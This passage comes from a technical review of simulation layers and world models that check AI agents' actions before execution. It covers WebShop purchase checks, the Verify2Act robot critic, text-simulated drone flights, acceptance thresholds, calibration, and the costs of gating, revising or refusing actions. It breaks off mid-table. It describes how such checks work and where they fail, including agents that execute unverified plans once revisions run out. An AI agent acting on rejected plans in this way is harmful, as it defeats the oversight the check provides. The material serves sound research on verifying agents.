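For each test step, the world model received the real history and had to predict the next state and the reward. An answer counted as correct only if both matched the real ones exactly. Besides ALFWorld and SciWorld, the test covered TextWorld (puzzle games in prose), WebShop (an imitation online shop) and StableToolBench (calls to online services). The table gives the best result among seven prompted models (including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) and the results of two small fine-tuned models (7 and 8 billion parameters).

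| Environment | Best prompted model, no examples | Best prompted model, three examples | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| SciWorld | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% | 70.5% |
| WebShop | 58.8% | 66.1% | 79.1% | 77.2% |
| StableToolBench | 0% | 0% | 48.9% | 49.3% |

Fine-tuned models scored highest in every environment, but some of their lead probably comes from learning how each environment words its responses. Without examples, GPT-5 scored 35.1% on ALFWorld, below the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. Three examples raised its score to 67.1%, though they are too few to teach a model much about how households work. Li and colleagues similarly note that TextWorld scores are lower bounds, because several phrasings can describe the same state.

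Other errors occur when a prediction depends on information the model can't access. In an example from StableToolBench, the agent asked a service for the identification codes of Japanese banks, and the fine-tuned model returned a correctly formatted list of invented banks and codes, such as "01234567". In TextWorld, where the model had no description of the unexplored rooms, it correctly predicted that a door would open onto a kitchen, but added an island and a note that weren't in the real game's description. WebShop's search results pose the same problem because predicting them requires information about the shop's catalogue. A check on a bank transfer or a product search can't rely on such predicted details, however fluent they are.

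Fine-tuning needs a lot of recorded experience. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o play through 40,000 episodes in each of the three text games and 70,000 in WebShop, with up to 50 turns per episode. Accuracy in the games levelled off after about 20,000 episodes, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters was almost as good as larger ones. Accuracy in WebShop kept improving up to about 70,000 episodes, and in StableToolBench it was still improving at 160,000 examples. In ALFWorld, agents had similar success rates inside the model and in the real game even with new layouts and new types of room, so the model had not just memorised the training rooms.

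In WebDreamer, Gu and colleagues found a smaller benefit from training. They had a program click and type at random on public websites, collecting 3.1 million interactions, and had a larger model describe how each one changed the screen. An agent using the resulting world model, Dreamer-7B, completed 21.9% of VisualWebArena tasks, compared with 17.2% when it used the same model before training and 23.6% when it used GPT-4o. Dreamer-7B's main benefit is that it is small and costs less to run than GPT-4o.

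When there are too few records for fine-tuning, developers can look up relevant knowledge and add it to the prompt. The survey by Li and colleagues describes one system that retrieves tutorials for the software being used. Another, WorldMind, turns failed predictions into stored rules, such as needing to hold a knife before slicing. Both depend on someone already having the relevant experience.

Exact matching also gives every word the same weight, although a decision may depend on just one. A predicted search page can be nearly identical to the real one and still leave out the product that the agent is looking for. The survey describes a training method, BehR, that rewards a world model according to the effect of its prediction on the agent's next action:

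reward = −|log π(a | ŝ) − log π(a | s)|

Here π(a | s) is the probability that a fixed reference agent takes the recorded action a in the real state s, and π(a | ŝ) is the same probability for the predicted state ŝ. Suppose the agent would click on the product with probability 0.8 on the real page and 0.1 on a predicted page that lacks the product. The reward is −|ln 0.1 − ln 0.8|, or about −2.1. A prediction that words the page differently but leaves the probability at 0.8 gets the maximum reward, 0.

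The accuracies in the table are averages over all kinds of steps, most of them harmless, such as opening a drawer or clicking on a size. They don't measure how often the model is right about the few actions that end a task or can't be undone, where mistaken predictions do the most harm. The prompted models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may need less help.

### Checking a purchase before making it

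Li and colleagues tested their world model as a check on an agent's actions in WebShop. The agent receives a request, such as men's loungewear with long sleeves and an elastic waistband, in extra large and a particular colour, for under 80 dollars. It searches, opens a product page, selects the options and clicks "buy now". The agent can undo any step before the purchase by going back a page, but the purchase ends the episode, so an agent that forgot to select the size can't correct the order.

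The check therefore applied only to the purchase. When the agent was about to buy, the world model predicted the result. If it predicted success, the purchase went ahead. If it predicted failure, the agent did not buy and continued shopping, so it could change an option or look for another product. Li and colleagues set a maximum number of checks per episode and measured the share of tasks that ended with the right purchase:

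| Agent | No checks | Up to 2 | Up to 4 | Up to 10 | Up to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0% | 7.5% | 7.6% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 29.4% | 32.4% | 33.9% | 34.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.7% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 29.4% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.1% | 23.6% | 23.6% | 23.1% | 25.1% |
| GPT-5 | 51.0% | 53.3% | 53.8% | 53.3% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.0% | 31.0% | 29.5% | 28.0% | 27.5% |
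| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 62.0% | 65.0% | 64.0% | 62.0% |

Every agent did better with checks than without, whatever the maximum number of checks. The average gain was 4.6 percentage points with up to two checks and 3.5 with up to 50. With up to two checks, GPT-4-turbo gained 15.6 points, while the other six agents gained 2.7 on average.

Most of these differences are small for a test of this size. WebShop's test set has 200 tasks, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and GPT-5's gain of two or three points could be due to chance. GPT-4-turbo's gain is too large to be due to chance. All seven agents improved, which also makes it unlikely that the check had no effect.

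More checks did not reliably help. GPT-4o improved steadily up to 50 checks, while GPT-4-turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with two. Li and colleagues suggest that each failed check adds text to the agent's history and changes its behavior, until the agent reaches situations that the world model's training data did not cover. They did not test this explanation separately, but they recommend a maximum of two to ten checks.

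The experiment also doesn't show why the check helped. When the check blocks a purchase, the agent has to look at the page again, and it might have found its own mistake if a simple message had told it to reconsider. Li and colleagues didn't test this. They also don't report how many bad and good purchases the check stopped. A rise in task success combines the two, and the person paying would want to know both.

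The agent in this experiment ran the check before every purchase until it reached the maximum. Letting the agent decide whether to run the check may not work as well. The survey by Li and colleagues cites a study in which some agents that could consult a world model did so in fewer than 1% of episodes.

### A critic for imagined robot plans

A robot's world model has to predict what a camera will see. Generating complete images is slow, and small errors in them build up over several steps. In *Verify2Act*, Eze and Crick (2026) avoid this by working with image features, the numbers that a trained vision network uses to summarise each patch of a picture. Their system checks plans for a small robot arm that puts coloured blocks in a bin, on top of each other or side by side.

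GPT-4o looks at the camera image and the instruction and proposes three plans. The world model then predicts the features after each step of each plan. Like the web models that describe changes, it predicts only the difference:

Ŝₜ₊₁ = Sₜ + f(z)

S stands for the features of all patches, z is a compressed code for the change, and f is a trained decoder that expands z into a change for every patch. To find z, the model starts from random numbers and shifts them in a direction that depends on the action and the last few frames. The action is a short text, such as "place red block to the left of blue block", and the model links the words in this text to individual patches. The earlier frames help the model keep track of a block while the gripper hides it.

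A second trained model, the critic, judges the predicted features in two ways. Its consistency score compares each predicted state with the one before it:

c = (1/H) × Σ cos(φ(Ŝₕ), φ(Ŝₕ₋₁))

H is the number of steps, φ is a learned summary of a state, and the cosine is 1 when two summaries point in the same direction. The critic learned this summary from pairs of consecutive and non-consecutive frames, so a low score suggests that the rollout contains an implausible jump. The critic also estimates its own uncertainty and discards rollouts when that uncertainty is too high. The goal score, g, is the estimated probability that the last predicted state satisfies the instruction. This score uses the position of every image patch, because a summary of the whole image can hardly distinguish "red left of blue" from "blue left of red".

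The system combines the goal score g and the consistency score c as αg + (1 − α)c, where α is a fixed weight, and accepts the best plan if the result is at least 0.5. A plan can meet this threshold without having a 50% chance of success. If α were 0.5, a smooth rollout with a consistency score of 0.9 would pass with a goal score of only 0.1. Neither score measures whether a plan obeys constraints, so the soup plan with the spoon would still get a high goal score.

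If no plan passes, GPT-4o proposes new ones, at most twice. If the critic still accepts none, the robot carries out the best available plan anyway.

Eze and Crick trained the world model and the critic only on scenes from a digital twin of the table. They then tested their system and three others on six tasks, running each task ten times per system. All four systems used GPT-4o and the same grasping and placing skills. One of the other three carried out GPT-4o's first plan without checking it. Another generated images of the outcome, and the third used RLA-WM, an earlier feature-based world model without the links to individual patches or the memory of earlier frames.

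| Measure | GPT-4o alone | Generated images | RLA-WM | Verify2Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 53.3% | 46.7% | 61.7% | 83.3% |
| Executed plans that were correct | 93.3% | 93.3% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Individual skills that succeeded | 69.2% | 61.5% | 73.0% | 82.5% |
| Planning time per call | 3.4 s | 30.0 s | 28.4 s | 24.0 s |

Correcting wrong plans can explain only a small part of the rise from 53.3% to 83.3%. GPT-4o's first plan was correct in 93.3% of episodes, so only four of its 60 plans were wrong. Correcting all four could have added at most four successes, but Verify2Act succeeded in 18 more episodes. The rest came from fewer slips while grasping and placing blocks, which the critic doesn't predict. Chance may explain some of that reduction, or the critic may have favoured plans that were easier to carry out. Eze and Crick acknowledge that the tasks left a verifier little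 room to improve the plans, and suggest testing it on scenes where more plans have unmet preconditions.

With RLA-WM, a weaker world model, the system could not verify 38% of its plans within the permitted revisions and carried them out anyway. These unverified plans succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 59% for the verified ones, so the critic's approval did not usefully predict whether the robot would succeed.

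A separate test without the arm gives better evidence about the predictions. Eze and Crick used simulation to determine which plans were correct in 42 real scenes, then had each world model rank the plans. Verify2Act put a correct plan first in 97.6% of scenes and RLA-WM in 71.4%, compared with about 6% for guessing. In these tests, a program first redrew the camera image in the style of the digital twin. On the original images, the rates fell to 71.4% and 23.8%. The redrawing works only for blocks lying on the table, so the lower figures may better indicate how the models would perform in a less orderly place.

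In a harder simulated task, fitting nuts in a cluttered scene, the plans needed more correction. GPT-4o alone succeeded in 17% of episodes and Verify2Act in 58%. Of the plans that Verify2Act's critic accepted, only 61.8% succeeded, compared with 78.9% for the image-generating system. That system completed almost as many episodes (55%), but each of its rollouts took 5.1 seconds, compared with 0.08 for Verify2Act. Neither experiment included plans that reach the goal but cause damage on the way.

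### Simulating a drone flight in words

A prompted language model can also stand in for a physics engine. *LLM-Driven Corrective Robot Operation Code Generation with Static Text-Based Simulation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses one to check Python programs that fly a drone. Drone developers usually test such programs in AirSim or Gazebo, two simulators that calculate the drone's motion. But setting these up for a new robot takes expertise, and a 15-minute flight can delay the check.

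In one drone-control system, a language model writes the program, a second model reads it and describes the flight in a paragraph, and a third compares the description with the task. The second model's prompt explains the available commands and a few rules, such as that the drone starts facing north, the X axis points north and the Z value falls as the drone climbs. In one example, the task was to fly five metres forward, but the program increased Y instead of X. The second model described a flight along the Y axis, the third identified this as east instead of north, and the first corrected the program.

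Wang and colleagues report a simulation accuracy of 97.5% with OpenAI's o3-mini and 100% with o4-mini. They wrote a correct program for each of 20 tasks and counted how often the model described the flight accurately, so these figures apply only to programs without mistakes. A model that tends to describe what the programmer seems to have intended could do well on this test and still overlook an error.

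A second test also included faulty programs and measured whether the third model reached the right verdict from the description. With o3-mini, it did so for 91.7% of correct programs and 90.0% of faulty ones, and with o4-mini, for 93.3% and 91.7%. For a faulty program, the model also had to explain the mistake properly, so it may have noticed some of the mistakes in the remaining 8% to 10% but explained them badly. Accuracy was almost the same when the descriptions were based on a real simulator, which suggests that most of the errors came from comparing the description with the task, not from simulating the flight.

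The final programs flew about as well as those that a real simulator had helped to correct. These are the success rates in AirSim:

| How the system checked the program | o3-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| A language model compared the code with the task directly | 43.3% | 33.3% |
| AirSim ran the code and returned numbers | 73.3% | 81.7% |
| AirSim ran the code, and a program put the flight into words | 85.0% | 88.3% |
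| A language model described the flight from the code | 85.0% | 90.0% |

The low figures in the first row show that a model was much better at judging a program after a separate step had described what the program would do. Removing the rules and worked examples from the prompt also lowered success with o3-mini from 85.0% to 71.7%. Wang and colleagues give no success rate for unchecked programs, so the total benefit of checking is unknown.

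The tasks suited a simulation in words because they consisted of 6 to 19 movements and turns in open air, which a reader can follow with simple arithmetic. On real machines, the system succeeded in about nine out of ten flights, but the tests included only eight tasks for the drone and eight for a small ground vehicle. The prompt contains nothing about wind, obstacles or battery charge, so a program that flies a square would get an accurate description of its route and pass the check even if a tree stood in the way.

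## How does a prediction become a decision to accept, revise or refuse?

The rule that turns predictions into a decision can waste good predictions. For example, Verify2Act's robot carried out a plan that its critic had rejected. The designer of a simulation layer has to decide how likely success must be before the agent acts, and what happens to plans below that threshold.

### Constraints as vetoes

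A broken constraint should stop a plan whatever else the simulator predicts. Predicted success is a matter of degree, so the rule can balance it against how bad a failure would be. Combining constraints and predicted success in one score lets a high chance of success outweigh a hazard. Suppose a score gives 70% of its weight to reaching the goal and 30% to safety, and plans pass at 0.65. The soup plan with the spoon gets 0.7 for heating the soup and 0 for safety, so it passes.

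With an uncertain simulator, a plan may break a constraint in some rollouts and not in others. The designer can then set a maximum violation rate, r_max, and accept a plan only if

r ≤ r_max and p > τ

r is the estimated probability of a violation, p is the predicted probability of success and τ is the acceptance threshold. A rollout with a violation counts as a failure in p, but a separate limit on r is still necessary. If τ is 0.85, a plan that starts a fire in one run out of ten and otherwise succeeds has a p of 0.9, so it would pass without that limit.

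### Deriving the acceptance threshold

Let B be the benefit if the plan succeeds, L the loss if it fails, and c the cost of refusing it, such as the time a person spends doing the job instead. Carrying out the plan has an expected value of pB − (1 − p)L, and refusing it has a value of −c. The agent should act when

pB − (1 − p)L > −c

which rearranges to

p > (L − c) / (B + L)

With B = 10, L = 90 and c = 5, the threshold is 85/100, or 0.85. Other values move it a long way:

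| Situation | B | L | c | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 10 | 90 | 5 | 0.85 |
| Refusing costs nothing | 10 | 90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Failure costs as much as success earns | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Failure is 11 times as costly as in the example | 10 | 990 | 5 | 0.985 |
| Refusing costs as much as failing | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Doctors face the same choice when they decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's version, in which the threshold is the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the formula for the case where not treating causes no loss, and adds that the ratio of loss to benefit is usually subjective and differs between clinicians and between patients. Whoever sets an agent's threshold makes the same kind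 of judgement, even if they choose 0.5 without much thought.

Chow's rule applies to machine-learning classifiers that may decline to answer, with a penalty c for declining. If a right answer brings no benefit and a wrong one a loss of 1, the formula for the threshold reduces to 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule doesn't need the exact probability. If the threshold is 0.8, the classifier answers whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. A simulation layer therefore has to be most accurate near its threshold.

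Revision raises the threshold for accepting a plan because it gives the agent a better alternative than refusing. If revising the plan has an expected value of V, after subtracting for the extra computation, the threshold becomes (L + V)/(B + L). Suppose B = 10, L = 90 and a revised plan would succeed 95% of the time. The revised plan then has an expected value of 5. Subtracting 1 for the extra computation gives V = 4, which raises the threshold to 0.94. A plan with p = 0.9 has an expected value of 0, which is better than refusing (−5) but worse than revising (4), so it should go back to the agent.

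### How many rollouts are enough

A simulator that always makes the same prediction for a given plan needs only one rollout of it. Repeated rollouts help when something varies between them, such as the exact position of the bowl, or when a world model draws its predictions at random. The layer can then estimate p as the share of rollouts that succeed.

Suppose 47 of 50 rollouts succeed. The estimate, p̂, is 0.94, comfortably above a threshold of 0.85, but another 50 rollouts could easily give a different number. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, shows how uncertain the estimate is:

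(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here n is the number of rollouts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 47 successes in 50, the interval runs from about 0.84 to 0.98. The estimate passes the threshold, but the lower end of the interval doesn't.

The simpler interval in many textbooks, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), is a poor choice here. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) explains that its width shrinks towards zero as p̂ approaches 0 or 1. After 50 successes in 50 rollouts, it would run from 1 to 1, which would imply that failure is impossible. The Wilson interval would run from about 0.93 to 1.

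*BEAVER* (2025) bases its decisions on a lower and an upper bound on the probability that a language model's response obeys a given rule, instead of a single estimate. It certifies a prompt as safe once the lower bound reaches the threshold, and as risky once the upper bound falls below it. When a plan's interval straddles the threshold, the layer should run more rollouts. If the next 50 also include 47 successes, the total of 94 in 100 gives an interval from about 0.88 to 0.97, and the plan passes. The designer should decide beforehand how many times the layer will check the interval, because a layer that recalculates after every rollout and stops at the first favourable interval will accept some plans by luck.

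Detecting rare violations takes more rollouts. If a plan breaks a constraint with probability r, the chance of seeing no violation in n independent rollouts is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for r gives an upper bound of roughly 3/n. So 300 rollouts without a violation show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1%, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. At 17 minutes per plan, as in the detailed household simulator OmniGibson, 300 rollouts run one after another would take 85 hours. At one second per plan, they would take five minutes.

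The interval and the 1% bound cover only sampling error. They describe how the plan would do if the simulator ran it many more times, not how it would do in the kitchen. If the simulator has no rule about metal in microwaves, all 300 rollouts of the soup plan will succeed, and running 3,000 would not reveal the problem.

A language model that judges whether each rollout succeeded can also introduce error. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against running statistics directly on such verdicts, even when the judge agrees well with people. He recommends having people label a small subset, using it to estimate the judge's bias, and correcting the result. For example, if the judge passes 94% of all rollouts, but its pass rate on the labelled subset is 6 percentage points higher than people's, the corrected estimate is 88%. The interval around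 that estimate must also account for uncertainty in the correction. Arawjo's software reports no statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels.

### Calibration

The threshold formula works only if p matches how often plans succeed. Suppose a simulation layer predicts a 0.9 probability of success for each of 100 plans. With a threshold of 0.85, all 100 go ahead, but only 70 succeed. At B = 10 and L = 90, their average value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 90 = −20, so refusing them all, at −5 each, would have been better.

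Calibration measures this agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. A common summary is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, the developer sorts predictions into bins, often ten of equal width, and compares the average prediction in each bin with the share of cases that turned out positive:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |p̄_b − f_b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b, N is the total, p̄_b is the average prediction and f_b is the observed share. The average error can be low even when the error is large in the bin that contains the threshold.

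A badly calibrated score can still be useful for ranking, as with agents' confidence in their own work. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (2026) tests a trigger that decides when an assistant should offer help. Its raw probabilities had a calibration error of 0.336, yet about 70% of the time they ranked a moment when help was needed above one when it wasn't. Developers can rescale such scores after training by comparing them with recorded outcomes. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns that, without this rescaling, Chow's rule is not appropriate for confidence scores estimated from data.

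Developers can also choose the threshold from past results. *Learning What to Skip* (2026) does this for a system that leaves out unnecessary steps when several language models work together. A threshold qualifies only if skipping steps didn't lower the average result on a separate set of records, and if a Wilson upper bound on the risk of a worse result stays below a limit. The system uses the qualifying threshold that saves the most, and if none qualifies for a kind of step, it never skips that kind. These conditions can also apply separately to each type of task, since an overall average may hide losses in one type. A simulation layer could use the same procedure with records of past plans, and might then approve kitchen plans automatically but send every payment to a person.

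Collecting these records is harder for refused plans, because nobody finds out whether they would have worked. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) partly solves this problem for a model's answers. Its system accepts answers that score above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one, and sends those in between to an oracle, a reliable source that it must use sparingly. It also sends the oracle a small random share of the other answers and uses the results to adjust both thresholds. For plans, the oracle could be an expert who reviews one refusal in twenty.

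### What a gate lets through

A gate is a check that only accepts or rejects. Suppose 80% of an agent's plans are good, and the gate accepts 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 plans:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good plans | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Bad plans | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Total | 760 | 240 | 1,000 |

Accepted plans succeed in 720 of 760 cases, or about 95%, compared with 80% without the gate. But the gate also rejects 240 plans, and a third of those (80) would have succeeded. Whether it is worth using depends on how much harm comes from carrying out a bad plan and from rejecting a good one.

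An accuracy figure combines both kinds of error, so the gate can be right 88% of the time and still accept one bad plan in five. A guarantee about one kind of error also doesn't cover the other. *E-valuator* (2025) notes that systems often treat a checking model's scores as probabilities of success, without any guarantee about the decisions that follow. Its method limits the share of successful runs that a checker wrongly flags, which in the table is 80 of the 800 good plans. It does not limit the share of bad plans that are accepted, such as the 40 in the table.

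### Accepting, ranking and sending back

In their survey, Li and colleagues order methods of checking an agent's actions by how strongly the methods intervene. A gate accepts or rejects one action, like the check before a WebShop purchase. A ranker compares several candidates and picks the best, as WebDreamer does. A corrector sends unsatisfactory candidates back for the agent to replace.

A simulator can be less accurate when it is used to rank plans than when it is used to accept or refuse each one, because the scores only have to be in the right order. The survey describes FOREAGENT, which predicts which of two machine-learning programs will perform better and runs only that one, saving hours of computation. But a ranker also needs a threshold to refuse anything, and WebDreamer doesn't have one.

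Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction*, built a corrector for web agents, called WAC. At each step of a task, it works as follows:

1. An action model proposes several actions, sometimes after asking the world model for advice, and a filter removes the clearly unreasonable ones.
2. The world model describes the page that would follow each remaining action.
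3. A judge model answers fixed questions to score each predicted result on the same scale as WebDreamer (0, 0.5 or 1), and gives a reason.
4. If the highest score reaches the threshold, the agent executes that action.
5. Otherwise, the rejected actions and the reasons go back to the action model, which proposes new ones. The best earlier candidates stay in the pool, and the loop returns to step 2.

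Because there are only three possible scores, the designer can't set a threshold that reflects a particular trade-off. For example, a threshold of 0.85 would have the same effect as a threshold of 1.

WAC completed 24.5% of 233 tasks on VisualWebArena, compared with 22.7% for both WebDreamer and a ReAct agent without simulation. On Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on live websites, it completed 16.0%, compared with 14.7% for WebDreamer and 12.7% for ReAct. WAC's lead over WebDreamer is about four tasks in each test. In the live test, a language model labeled each task a success or failure, and its labels match people's only 85% of the time, so labeling errors could easily account for the four-task lead.

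Shen and colleagues also added WAC's parts to WebDreamer one at a time on 56 shopping-advert tasks. Sending actions back raised the success rate from 32.1% to 33.9%, and adding advice from the world model raised it to 35.7%, a gain of one completed task at each step. Li and colleagues describe WAC as consistently better than ranking alone. It did score higher in every comparison, but the differences are too small to show how much regeneration helps. Shen and colleagues also present the loop as a way to avoid risky actions, but the experiments measure only completed tasks.

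### Feedback and the end of the revision budget

Useful feedback identifies the broken rule, the cause of the violation, the step at fault and the steps that passed. For the soup plan, it would list a violation in step 5 and none in steps 1 to 4, so the agent is less likely to rewrite parts that already work. Feedback should also distinguish observed facts from predicted ones, so that the agent can check whether there is a spoon in the bowl before it changes the plan.

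Every loop of this kind needs a limit, partly because each new attempt gives a bad plan another chance to pass. When WAC reaches its limit, it executes the action with the highest score so far, even if that score is below the threshold. Shen and colleagues criticise earlier agents for having to commit to an action when none is satisfactory, but WAC also has to do this if no action passes before the limit.

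Under the threshold formula, running out of revisions is not a reason to act. If the best plan has p = 0.6, with B = 10 and L = 90, its expected value is −30 regardless of how many revisions preceded it, while refusing has a value of −5. Executing the best candidate when revisions run out makes sense only if failure would do little harm. For a purchase or a deletion, the layer should refuse by default.

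Refusing a plan doesn't have to end the task. The layer can ask a person, or let the agent carry out the steps it can undo and gather more information. *Predicting LLM Planning Performance with Logistic Regression*, a student poster by Chezhian about a check without simulation, proposes a new prompt, a stronger model or a conventional planning program for cases below its threshold. The poster sets the threshold to maximise F1, a measure that counts false acceptances and false rejections equally, so that threshold would suit an agent only if both errors did about the same harm.

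### The price of refusing when unsure

In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) measured how many correct actions are lost by using a cautious check to avoid silent errors. The check inspects a command or file change before it takes effect, without simulating it, and tests only whether the action is valid and unambiguous. He sorted outcomes into success, clean failure (the action doesn't take effect and the agent knows it) and silent failure (the action has the wrong effect without any error message).

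For shell commands, the check tests whether the syntax is correct, the program exists, and the program's help text lists the command's options. Althoubi tried it on 1,986 valid commands and 7,944 invalid ones that he made by altering valid commands.

| Checks used | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax and program name | 50.0% | 0% |
| Also options with long names | 73.5% | 2.3% |
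| Also most other options, skipping an ambiguous kind | 95.8% | 7.0% |
| All options | 95.8% | 10.0% |

All the false alarms came from real options that the check had failed to extract from the help text. Skipping the ambiguous kind of option missed no errors in the table because none of the artificial errors was of that kind, so the result may not hold for real mistakes. Althoubi suggests blocking a command only for bad syntax or a missing program, and warning about a suspicious option. Only checks that made no mistakes in the test could then block a command, but half of the invalid commands would get at most a warning.

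Four out of five commands in the test were invalid, so false alarms look less important than they would be in practice. All 42 commands that Althoubi collected from a Claude model were valid. If 95% of an agent's commands were valid, then of every 1,000 commands, the version with all options would flag 95 valid ones and about 48 invalid ones, so two-thirds of its alarms would be false.

A second experiment concerned changes to program files. An agent often reads a file, the file changes slightly, and the agent's edit then arrives at the wrong place. Edits that named line numbers silently corrupted the file in 99.1% of these trials. Edits that quoted the text to replace did better, and the results depended on how closely the quotation had to match:

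| Required match | Applied correctly | Silent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 17.6% | 0% |
| Exact except for spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Approximate | 97.7% | 2.3% |

Approximate matching was much less safe for edits with several parts, 39.3% of which went silently wrong. Althoubi's guard accepts an approximate match only if it is at least 90% similar and clearly better than the next best place in the file. The guard made one silent error in 8,320 trials but applied only 51% of single edits to changed files, compared with 98% for approximate matching. When it refuses an edit, it reports the ambiguous match and the runner-up so that the agent can write a more specific edit.

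The values in the threshold formula can help to choose between approximate matching and the guard. In 100 single edits to changed files, approximate matching applies about 47 more edits correctly than the guard and avoids about 49 refusals, but adds 2.3 silent errors. With B = 10 and c = 5, the guard is better only if the loss from a silent error is more than about 310. The loss may well be that large in a payment system, but probably isn't in a draft that a test program will check next.

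The check doesn't evaluate whether an action is a good idea, so a correctly written command that deletes the wrong folder passes every test. But the check takes about 2.5 milliseconds per command, so a simulation layer can run it first and simulate only the commands that pass.

### Looking for evidence against an action

A decision rule can also require a search for reasons to stop. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo et al., 2026) argues that a wrong action often passes every test that looks for evidence in its favor. For example, an agent asked to split last night's dinner bill among the people who came may confirm the amount and the guest list but miss a message from a guest who cancelled.

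Their system, BlackSwan, steps in before any action that changes something:

1. *Expect*: the model predicts what the action will achieve.
2. *Suspect*: it lists specific ways in which the action could be wrong, and ties each to part of the program code that it is about to run. It finishes the list before it looks for new evidence.
3. *Test*: it checks each suspicion against earlier observations or with new actions that only read information. It then marks the suspicion as true, false or deferred.

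A single suspicion that proves true blocks the action, and the model uses the evidence to write a replacement. Deferred suspicions don't block the action. They usually concern effects that only execution would reveal, so a simulator could help with them. Reading the real state can reveal facts that a simulator's description leaves out, as when a robot that suspects there is something in the soup looks into the bowl.

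Oh and colleagues tested BlackSwan mainly on AppWorld, a set of nine simulated apps in which agents handle requests such as payments and messages. The table shows how many of the 417 harder tasks an agent based on Qwen3.5-27B completed. ACE gives the agent written advice from earlier tasks, and ACCORD checks for evidence that an action's requirements are met.

| System | With extended reasoning | Without |
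|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no check | 58.4% | 48.0% |
| ACE | 65.5% | 56.3% |
| ACCORD | 63.5% | 55.0% |
| BlackSwan | 84.7% | 81.5% |

Oh and colleagues had to rebuild ACCORD from its description, and its developers reported a higher figure, 69.8%, but BlackSwan's lead is large by either figure. BlackSwan also beat ReAct with three other models, and in WebShop it raised the share of successful purchases from 38.1% to 50.8%.

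A further comparison separated the search for counter-evidence from the written list, again without extended reasoning:

| Question to the model | List written before testing | No written list |
|---|---|---|
| How could this action be wrong? | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| What must be true for this action? | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Asking the model how the action could be wrong made almost no difference unless it first committed to a list of doubts before checking them. Oh and colleagues suggest that a model that raises and checks doubts at the same time tends to pick doubts it expects to resolve easily.

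BlackSwan's checks are expensive. With three of the four models, it completed 1.39 to 2.25 times as many tasks as ReAct but cost 1.5 to 9.4 times as much. It also rejected 54.4% of the actions it checked, compared with 8.4% for ACCORD. Some of these rejections may have been mistaken, but the higher completion rates suggest that revision did more good than harm.

The verdicts are easiest to assess on the last action of each task. BlackSwan rejected that action in 20.7% of tasks that failed and 2.9% of tasks that succeeded. ACCORD, whose instructions tell it to approve by default, rejected it in 1.8% of failed tasks and 4.1% of successful ones. A rejection from BlackSwan was therefore a warning sign, but it did not reject the last action in about four in five failed tasks. These percentages can't be read directly as rates of false acceptance and false rejection, because when a rejection saves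 a task, that task counts as a success.

When an instruction has several reasonable readings, the same suspicion can return after every revision and use up the budget. Oh and colleagues propose, as future work, treating a recurring suspicion as a sign of ambiguity and asking the user what they meant.

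## When does stopping or revising a plan make results worse?

A check can lower an agent's success rate even when it catches most failures, because stopping or changing a plan may spoil one that would have worked as well as save one that would have failed. Which effect is larger depends on how often the agent fails without the check and how it responds to an interruption.

### Recoveries and disruptions

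To measure the balance, a developer runs the same tasks with and without the check. A *recovery* is a task that fails without the check and succeeds with it. A *disruption* is a task that succeeds without the check and fails with it. Let f be the failure rate without the check, r the share of those failures that turn into successes, and d the share of successes that turn into failures. Then

change in success = r f − d (1 − f)

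The check raises the success rate only if this is above zero, which means

f > d / (r + d)

Suppose a check recovers 30% of failures (r = 0.3) and disrupts 10% of successes (d = 0.1). The break-even failure rate is then 0.1/0.4, or 25%. If the agent fails 20 tasks out of 100, the check recovers 6 failures but disrupts 8 successes, so success falls from 80% to 78%. If the agent fails 40, the check recovers 12 and disrupts 6, so success rises from 60% to 66%. Verify2Act's planner started with 93.3% of its plans correct, so there were few failures to recover compared with the number of correct plans that could be disrupted.

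### A critic that ranked failures well and still did harm

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, derive this condition and test it with a critic, a small language model that reads an agent's steps and predicts, without simulation, whether the task will fail. On tasks not in its training data, the critic reached an AUROC of 0.94, meaning it scored a failing case above a successful one 94% of the time.

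When the critic estimated a probability of failure above 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or let the action stand and added a warning to reconsider. Vasudev and colleagues tested both methods, with and without calibrating the critic, on 100 HotPotQA questions (which require combining several facts), 30 GAIA tasks (research and tool use) and 202 ALFWorld household tasks.

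| Tasks | Agent | Success without critic | Success with critic, worst to best version |
|---|---|---|---|
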